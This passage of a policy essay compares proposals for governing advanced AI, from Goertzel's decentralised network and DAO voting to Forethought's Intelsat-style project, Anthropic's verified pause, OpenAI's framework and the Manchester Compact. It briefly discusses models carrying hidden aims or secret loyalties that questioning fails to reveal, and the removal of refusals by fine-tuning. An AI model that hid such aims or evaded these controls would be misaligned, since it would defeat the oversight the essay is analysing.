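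He accepts that a determined state might reconstruct enough of the network's advantage to compete, and relies on lead-scaling to keep the original ahead. More members bring more knowledge and experience, so a breakaway group has to catch up with a network that is still improving. Bitcoin has kept its lead even though anyone can copy its code. Several groups have done so, but their currencies are worth far less because fewer people accept them. But money is useful only if other people accept it, while an AI that can find flaws in software is useful to an attacker even if nobody else joins their network.

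The first and fifth conditions are therefore in tension. AGI must need so little hardware that no company or government can control the supply, yet so much participation that no company or government can do without the public. Both can hold if the scarce resource is something only a large and varied membership can supply, such as practical knowledge from thousands of hospitals and workshops. But a large state has hospitals and workshops too, and a big technology company can pay for access to them. AI good enough to improve itself could probably also generate much of its own experience.

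The value of preventing copying also depends on how long a rebuilt network would take to match the original. If it took ten years, members might use the lead to strengthen their defences. If it took six months, the protection would add fairly little to the lead that closed developers already have over open-weight ones.

### Inspecting a controller that nobody can see

In his first essay, Goertzel promises a system whose reasoning people can read, but in his second he hides the part that directs the reasoning. These two aims are partly compatible. If the network concluded that a medicine was safe, members could read the evidence it used, check each logical step, and see which participants contributed. But they could not see why it consulted three clinical trials and ignored a fourth.

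A correct chain of reasoning can still mislead people in this way, just as a lawyer can mislead a court by citing only the helpful cases. If somebody had trained the controller to steer the network away from evidence against their company, each published step might look sound. Questioning the network might not reveal the bias either, since questions alone failed to reveal the hidden aim in the audit by Marks and colleagues.

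Goertzel plans a separate layer for audits, with records of who approved each protected step, human review, and cryptographic proofs that reveal only selected facts. Such a proof could show that the network had used the approved version of the controller, but not that this version was honest. Auditors could run their tests on the secret shares without assembling them, but this would be slow, and they would have to know in advance what to calculate. They could also rebuild the controller in a guarded room, but that would create the readable copy the design is meant to prevent.

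A reasonable compromise might be to let several independent teams examine each version before the members split it into shares. The members would have to trust those teams not to keep copies, and would need a new examination whenever the controller changed substantially. Goertzel wants the controller to change constantly as a defence against imitation, so the audits would always be somewhat out of date.

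### Who would control the votes

Members would have to decide which tasks count as dangerous, who may join and when to change the rules. Goertzel admits that people with large stakes could take control of these decisions, and that nobody has fully solved this problem. The best evidence comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), most of which manage financial software. Their members usually have one vote for each token (unit of digital currency) they hold. Software then carries out many of the decisions.

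Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, studied 54 DAOs in which members can pass their votes to delegates. In the median organisation, the largest delegate held 42 per cent of the delegated votes and the ten largest held 98 per cent. Median turnout was 4.3 per cent of all tokens, so someone with about 2.2 per cent of all tokens could win a simple majority. In 24 of the 38 organisations for which the researchers could calculate it, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the quorum, the minimum for a valid decision. They point out that meeting a quorum isn't the same as winning, and that concentrated voting power doesn't prove abuse.

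Growth may not solve the problem. In a smaller group of 28 DAOs, those with more valuable currencies had more token holders and delegates, but their votes were not clearly more evenly spread. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result is still a reason for caution about a plan that relies on a larger membership for both intelligence and legitimacy.

Some of the concentration comes from rules that DAOs introduced to make voting safer or easier. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 large DAOs and identifies three such rules: registering tokens before a vote, locking them up for a time (staking), and delegating votes. In 32 of the 36 DAOs that required registration, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. Goertzel's network would adopt some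 of the rules that seem to have concentrated power elsewhere. It is to use staking, and an interview in DL Research names delegated proof of stake, in which token holders elect the operators who validate transactions, as one of its democratic mechanisms.

Small stakes alone don't explain low turnout. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites an average turnout of 6.3 per cent in DAOs, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional companies. It suggests that AI agents could vote on behalf of people who don't take part, but warns that people might then lose control over the decisions. That would be particularly bad in an organisation that exists to control AI.

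People have already exploited these weaknesses. In 2024 a large investor in the lending service Compound gathered enough tokens to pass a proposal that sent some of Compound's reserves to a vault the investor controlled. In 2022 an attacker borrowed enough money to win a vote at another DAO, Beanstalk, and repaid the loan within the same transaction. The attack cost Beanstalk $182 million. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes users who held tokens only long enough to pass their own proposals, which members later found harmful and reversed. If a temporary majority used an AI network to design a pathogen, a later vote could not reverse that.

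The planned safeguards include time locks, which make the system wait after a vote before carrying out the decision. A delay would have stopped the Beanstalk attacker from repaying the loan before anyone noticed. But as Madhwal and colleagues observe, a delay helps only if somebody notices the danger and has the authority to cancel the decision. Many DAOs give this authority to a small emergency committee, which can act quickly but is also a new centre of power.

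Goertzel also wants votes to depend on reputation as well as tokens, and a constitution that limits what a majority can do. Reputation is a sensible addition because nobody can borrow it just long enough to win a vote. But founders and early members would start with most of it, and somebody would have to write the formula that measures it. The constitution could forbid some uses of the network, but members would still have to interpret it, and most members of existing DAOs don't vote.

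A voluntary alliance can also lose members. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that one of the ASI Alliance's three founding organisations resigned in October 2025, about a year and a half after the alliance began, because it wanted independent control over the economics of its currency. If the holders of more than a third of the shares left a network with a two-thirds threshold, the remaining members couldn't run the controller. Members could lower the threshold in advance, but it would then take fewer dishonest members to steal the controller.

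### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, shares Goertzel's distrust of concentrated power but has long criticised voting by token. He argued in 2021 that token holders can sell or lend their votes to people who don't care what happens to the organisation. But *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) cites him for the view that shared management can beat central management in some settings, because many people together may know more than a few executives.

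His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposes d/acc as an approach to AI and other dangerous technologies. The "d" stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack and that work without a powerful central authority. Examples include air filters, faster vaccines, secure software and tools that help large groups check facts.

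Goertzel wants one shared AI to stay ahead of everyone who might misuse a copy, while Buterin's plan, d/acc, doesn't depend on any particular AI staying ahead. An air filter protects a school regardless of who built the pathogen or which model they used, so d/acc is most useful in biology, where Goertzel's network is weakest. A community that can't agree on how to govern an AI can still buy air filters. But filters and secure software would not be enough against an AI far more capable than people, and they take years to install.

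In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that defence might not be ready in time if such AI arrived soon. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. Each approval would apply to all chips or none, so officials couldn't exempt favoured users.

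Buterin's emergency pause would work only if advanced AI still depended on large data centres, and Goertzel expects that dependence to end. If Hyperon produced AGI on ordinary computers, the pause would switch off the large data centres and leave Goertzel's network running. Goertzel might see this as a strength, but it would be one only if the network's members could be trusted to stop when everyone else had to.

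### What exists so far

Part of the system is working. On 8 December 2026, SingularityNET announced a public test version of ASI:Chain, the blockchain the network is supposed to run on. The same day, it gave a first group of 100 testers access to Omega Hive, a service in which teams of AI agents work alongside people. A user can trace an agent's mistake to the belief behind it, see who contributed the belief and how confident the agent was, and correct it. One agent has worked with about 60 researchers since February.

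These features could make an AI's reasoning easier to inspect, though the description comes from the developer. Goertzel says Omega Hive is not yet human-level AGI. Its agents combine logical reasoning with a language model, so they don't yet show that advanced AI can work without models trained in large data centres.

Much of the rest is still a plan. ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain*, an undated roadmap from before the public test, marks a basic version of the blockchain and its wallet as complete. It lists outside security audits, democratic governance and the first section of the network for Hyperon as "Not Started", and has no entry for the secret-shared controller. Goertzel describes his mathematical work on the controller as just beginning.

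A fairly small experiment could test his central claim before the network is powerful enough to be dangerous. The developers could build a controller for harmless problems, split it among a few hundred computers, and give an independent team the public code, some of the shares and a fixed budget. If the team's copy solved nearly as many problems as the whole network, the design would need to change. If it solved far fewer, the developers could repeat the test with a larger budget and more time, and begin to learn how much protection secret sharing provides.

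## Joint projects and shared rules between states

Goertzel expects governments to have little control over a network that runs on ordinary computers. Other proposals rely on governments, because governments can inspect and punish developers and because a handful of countries control the supply of advanced chips. Governments could build advanced AI together in one project they govern jointly, or they could let many projects build it under common rules. A joint project would have the best AI, so safety would depend mainly on who controls the project. Under common rules, several developers would keep their own AI, and safety would depend on whether anyone can catch and stop a developer that breaks the rules.

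### An AGI project modelled on Intelsat

In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat, a consortium that owned and ran communications satellites. Members invested money, earned a return and had votes in proportion to their stakes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

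The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would agree not to let anyone else do so. Forethought wants this monopoly mainly to gain time. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, the project could slow down for a few months without a competitor overtaking it. It could also hold back the most dangerous uses, and it would have only one set of weights to guard.

Nine countries would be founders. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making chips. Taiwan, despite its chip factories, would not be a founder. All non-founders, including China, could invest later, with Taiwan doing so under the name "Chinese Taipei".

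The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries "in good standing" would share 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could also buy non-voting shares.

Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval, and they would have to let inspectors check that the model couldn't automate much AI research. A non-member that respected the same limit and didn't attack members would be in good standing. It would receive some of the profits, paid access to the models the project chose to offer, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the limit would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with members. Forethought hopes the benefits will give outsiders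 less reason to steal the weights or race.

### Who would control the project

Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one democracy. A single country may elect a leader who wants to be a dictator, but the typical leader in a group of democracies probably doesn't. This argument depends on the typical leader making the decisions, but with 52 per cent of the votes, the American president would win every ordinary decision even if all the other leaders objected.

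Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company to hire, what aims the AI may have, when to deploy a model and whether a country is in good standing. The United States would normally need allies to reach two-thirds, but shares held by companies carry no votes, which could weaken this check. If companies bought 22 of the 23 per cent on offer, only 78 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States' 52 per cent would be exactly two-thirds of those. Forethought's summary, though not the draft treaty, adds a better safeguard by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree. Any four of the nine founders, such as the four chip-making countries, could then block a major decision.

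The list of major decisions includes neither approving a large training run nor raising the limit of 10²⁷ operations. The draft would therefore allow the United States to approve a run for itself that it had forbidden to everyone else.

The physical controls might matter more than the votes. Half of the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might reject the kill switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them, but the United States could then keep using its own chips.

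The draft sets no terms for leaving. A small founder would probably stay, because leaving would mean losing its votes, profits and right to buy the best chips. The United States would have much less to lose, since it would keep half the computers and probably most of the engineers. Its partners could refuse to sell it chips or chip-making machines, but the chips it already had would keep working for years.

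Most of the world's people would have almost no say. If every country were in good standing, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the shares, although it has more than a sixth of the world's population. Forethought acknowledges the problem but suspects that the United States would not accept less influence and that the project could not succeed without US participation.

The American share of votes in Intelsat started at about 61 per cent and fell below half after a permanent treaty replaced the temporary one in 1973. Forethought also proposes a temporary treaty, to be replaced by a permanent one by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes sooner. But other countries gained influence in Intelsat as they used more satellite capacity, whereas a country that controls AGI may need its partners less each year. Rival satellite networks were also safer than rival AGI projects would be,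 because the AGI projects would be in a race. The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it ran alongside Intelsat without harm.

Forethought tentatively prefers this plan to a purely American project, regulated companies or a project led by the United Nations. It has become less sure, partly because it now thinks companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If they do, a monopoly would still concentrate power, but the extra time it gave for solving alignment would be unnecessary.

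### CERN and the allied partnership

Many people who want a joint project call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. European countries created CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any of them to build alone, and AI training is becoming similarly expensive. Each CERN member has one vote however much it pays, so a rich country can't gain control just by paying more. In an AI laboratory run this way, the country hosting the computers or the scientists in charge would be more likely to take control. The host country could seize the computers, and few governments could follow the scientists' work.

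A state can easily leave CERN without disrupting the laboratory's research, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. But a state that left a joint AI laboratory with trained staff and a copy of the model would become a new competitor. CERN's founding convention also requires it to make its results public. An AI laboratory that followed this rule would publish its own frontier models, but without the rule it would lose much of what people admire about CERN.

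Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, rejects the comparison with CERN in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) because CERN's work has little military use, which allowed rival countries to take part. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He explores a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies, and compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

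Belfield ranks his partnership against private companies and a national project on seven criteria. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and several depend on allies being able to restrain the United States. Yet he expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who would probably have no votes. The computers would be on American soil, guarded by American security agencies.

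The allies could still threaten to leave. Belfield points out that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dominate much of the chip supply chain, that Britain and Canada have many AI researchers, and that Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. Together they could slow an American project or start their own. He doubts that they would, partly because the Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China. An ally that left would withdraw its money and future supplies, but it would not have the model.

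Little would stop the United States from excluding its allies once it had what it needed. Belfield cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no part in the project's decisions, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

Whatever its voting rules, an allied project would make it hard for a US president to start a secret training run or plan a surprise attack, because officials and engineers from several countries would be working on the system. China might therefore fear it less than a purely American project, though China, Russia and most poorer countries would still be outside it.

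If a pilot went well, chip makers could sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively, and the remaining private and national projects would merge into it. The partnership would then be a single Western project, with the effects on racing and power that Hadshar and Davidson describe. Belfield says the case for his plan is much weaker if frontier training no longer needs enormous data centres.

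### One trainer and many sellers

A joint project could train AI and leave companies to sell it. One organisation would do all the large-scale pretraining, test the model for catastrophic dangers, and do only the further training needed for those tests. Five or more companies would then fine-tune the model, build products with it, check that each product was safe and compete for customers. The organisation would have to stay out of every other activity, including politics.

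If a single trainer licensed its models to competing companies, it would lose its power over customers. Someone who disliked one company's prices or rules could switch to another, and no single firm could decide what everybody's assistant said about an election. The arrangement would also end the race between Western companies to train larger models. The trainer might still take most of the profit through licence fees, because the companies would have no other supplier, so somebody would have to regulate the fees.

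This arrangement would leave the trainer's power over the model intact. The trainer would choose what the model learned, when to release a better one and perhaps who got a licence. A secret loyalty added in pretraining could reach every company's products at once. The trainer would also have each new model before anyone else, including versions that do AI research. If its leaders wanted to use those versions for something else, only the inspectors would be there to stop them.

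Belfield suggests sending the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country. He compares the organisation that trains the model to a plant that makes low-enriched uranium for power stations while international inspectors check that none goes missing. The comparison makes AI look easier to control than it is. Low-enriched uranium needs a great deal of further enrichment before anyone can build a bomb from it, whereas a company with the weights could remove the model's refusals with a little fine-tuning, and one leak would put the model on the internet.

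The trainer could instead keep the weights and let companies fine-tune the model on the trainer's own computers. That would reduce the risk of a leak, but it would let the trainer watch every company and cut any of them off. The audit by Marks and colleagues suggests that companies without the weights would also find it harder to detect a hidden loyalty in the model.

### Anthropic's verified pause

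Shared rules avoid leaving AI training to a single developer, but they require a way to make many developers comply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets out one such rule, the pause that Goertzel thinks nobody could enforce. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. The company thinks AI may eventually design its successors without human help, which could increase the risk that people lose control.

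Anthropic says it expects to pause if other developers at or near the frontier also pause and everyone can verify it. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, none of which Anthropic specifies. A laboratory six months behind would probably want to catch up first.

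Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic expects detecting a training run to be much harder than detecting nuclear missiles was, because a run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other uses. It expects confirming that nobody is training a model to be harder still. The incentive to cheat is also very strong, since a developer that continued in secret could take the lead.

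Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as its example of successful verification. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades to build, longer than it thinks the world has. They can also end, as this one did after the United States accused Russia of cheating and left in 2019.

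The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that even perfect detection would not let governments force a large, unwilling country to comply. It adds that an effective pause would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing.

The objection about force is correct, but a pause might hold without force. Each country could stay in because it preferred a joint pause to a joint race and knew that the others would restart if it cheated. This works only if the others catch cheating quickly. If a secret training run takes six months to detect and the leaders are four months apart, the cheat may already be ahead when the others find out. The worry about surveillance depends on how much equipment dangerous training needs. Inspectors could probably confine themselves to large data centres today, but they would have to look in many more places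 if training came to need much less equipment.

Support for preparing a pause goes beyond Anthropic. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools a pause would need, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Their letter suggests that many people in rival companies would welcome the option to pause, though it can't show that the tools would work.

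### OpenAI's national framework

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) argues that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide how fast AI advances. It proposes starting with American law. Congress would require safety plans, yearly audits, whistleblower protection and secure storage of model weights. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

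But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Officials would therefore learn a good deal about the pace of AI, but they would need another law to order a slowdown. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks, which would leave less protection if Congress passed a weak law.

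Under the plan, outside assessors would periodically examine powerful models that companies use only internally, such as the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and measure how close AI is to improving itself. The plan's rule on reporting incidents, written before that attack, applied to deployed models. In September, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, extended the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that developers should also have to warn any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during testing.

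The two companies' positions are closer than they first appear. Six days after OpenAI published its framework, its chief executive and chief scientist called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). Lehane later asked for compatible international standards on when to slow or stop. Anthropic starts with verification between developers in different countries, whereas OpenAI starts with a law in one country and hopes to expand from there. American courts could enforce OpenAI's proposed rules on American companies fairly soon, but those rules wouldn't bind a developer in China.

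### The Manchester Compact and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Two governments have started work on broader agreements. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

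The Compact binds no one so far, because no country has signed it and the announcement mentions no inspections or penalties. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. The G20 works by consensus and has no court or police, so any enforcement would have to come from its members' own laws. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, although a text that both accept may be vague.

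The first aim is also more than anyone can currently guarantee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Reporting incidents and allowing independent checks are more practical aims, and Britain could require both by law now, but it plans to seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law would reach at least one frontier developer.

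China's effort is further along as an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among them. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026). The United States is not a member.

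Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, describes members' commitments in general terms, such as cooperating and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. It mentions no limits on training, no inspectors and no penalties. The Foreign Ministry says that the organisation (WAICO) will concentrate on helping poorer countries build their own AI. That may be very valuable to members that other plans ignore, but it doesn't restrain developers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. It's therefore too early to tell whether China will dominate it, though starting and hosting it gives China a considerable advantage.

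### When a non-member publishes a frontier model

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on the day those 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai. Ferrari (2026) notes in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that one index then ranked the model fourth among all models. If a company in a country outside an agreement published the weights of a model at least as close to the frontier of its day, the members would have limited options.

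| Arrangement | What members can do before publication | What they can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Refuse to sell the country advanced chips | Stop its payments and AI-related trade |
| CERN-style laboratory | Offer it membership | Study the model |
| Allied partnership | Withhold chips | Continue to withhold chips |
| Verified pause | Offer to pause together | End the pause |
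| OpenAI's national framework | Tighten American chip controls | Keep the model off government computers until someone evaluates it |
| Manchester Compact | Apply diplomatic pressure | Test the model and share warnings |
| WAICO | Apply diplomatic pressure | Help members use or assess the model |

Forethought's project has the strongest penalties, but a model like K3 might not trigger them. K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, pretraining it on 50 trillion tokens, a generous guess, would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or about a thirtieth of the proposed limit. The project could lower the limit, but a country's good standing depends on how large a model it trains, not on whether it publishes the weights.

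Even if the members punished the country, people everywhere, including in member countries, could still download the model. The project would lose its monopoly on everything the model could do, and its time to work on safety would shrink to whatever lead its unpublished models still had. If a single trainer licensed many sellers, the sellers could also switch to the free model, which would weaken the trainer's hold over them but bypass its safety tests.

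A pause would come under pressure even before the model appeared. If the leading developers stopped while an open-weight developer four months behind continued at the same pace, it would catch up in four months and then pull ahead. Members could hardly stay paused after that. Anthropic's condition that everyone at or near the frontier must take part reflects this risk, but it also means that one capable developer can prevent a pause by staying out.

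National rules would do even less about copies in private hands. Lehane opposes turning rules for frontier AI into a policy on open weights, so OpenAI's framework isn't meant to stop developers from releasing them. Ferrari expects China to use WAICO to promote its open models to other governments, which could speed up their spread.

The useful measures all have to be taken before a frontier model is published, so an agreement must include the countries whose companies could publish one. At present these are mainly the United States and China. Together they could count advanced chips, limit the size of training runs and refuse to supply countries that did not join. They would also have to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres, and the rest of the world would depend on two governments it could not overrule.

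Forethought's proposal would include China only as a later investor with a small share of the votes. China has little reason to accept a limit on training that the United States could lift for itself by a simple majority vote.
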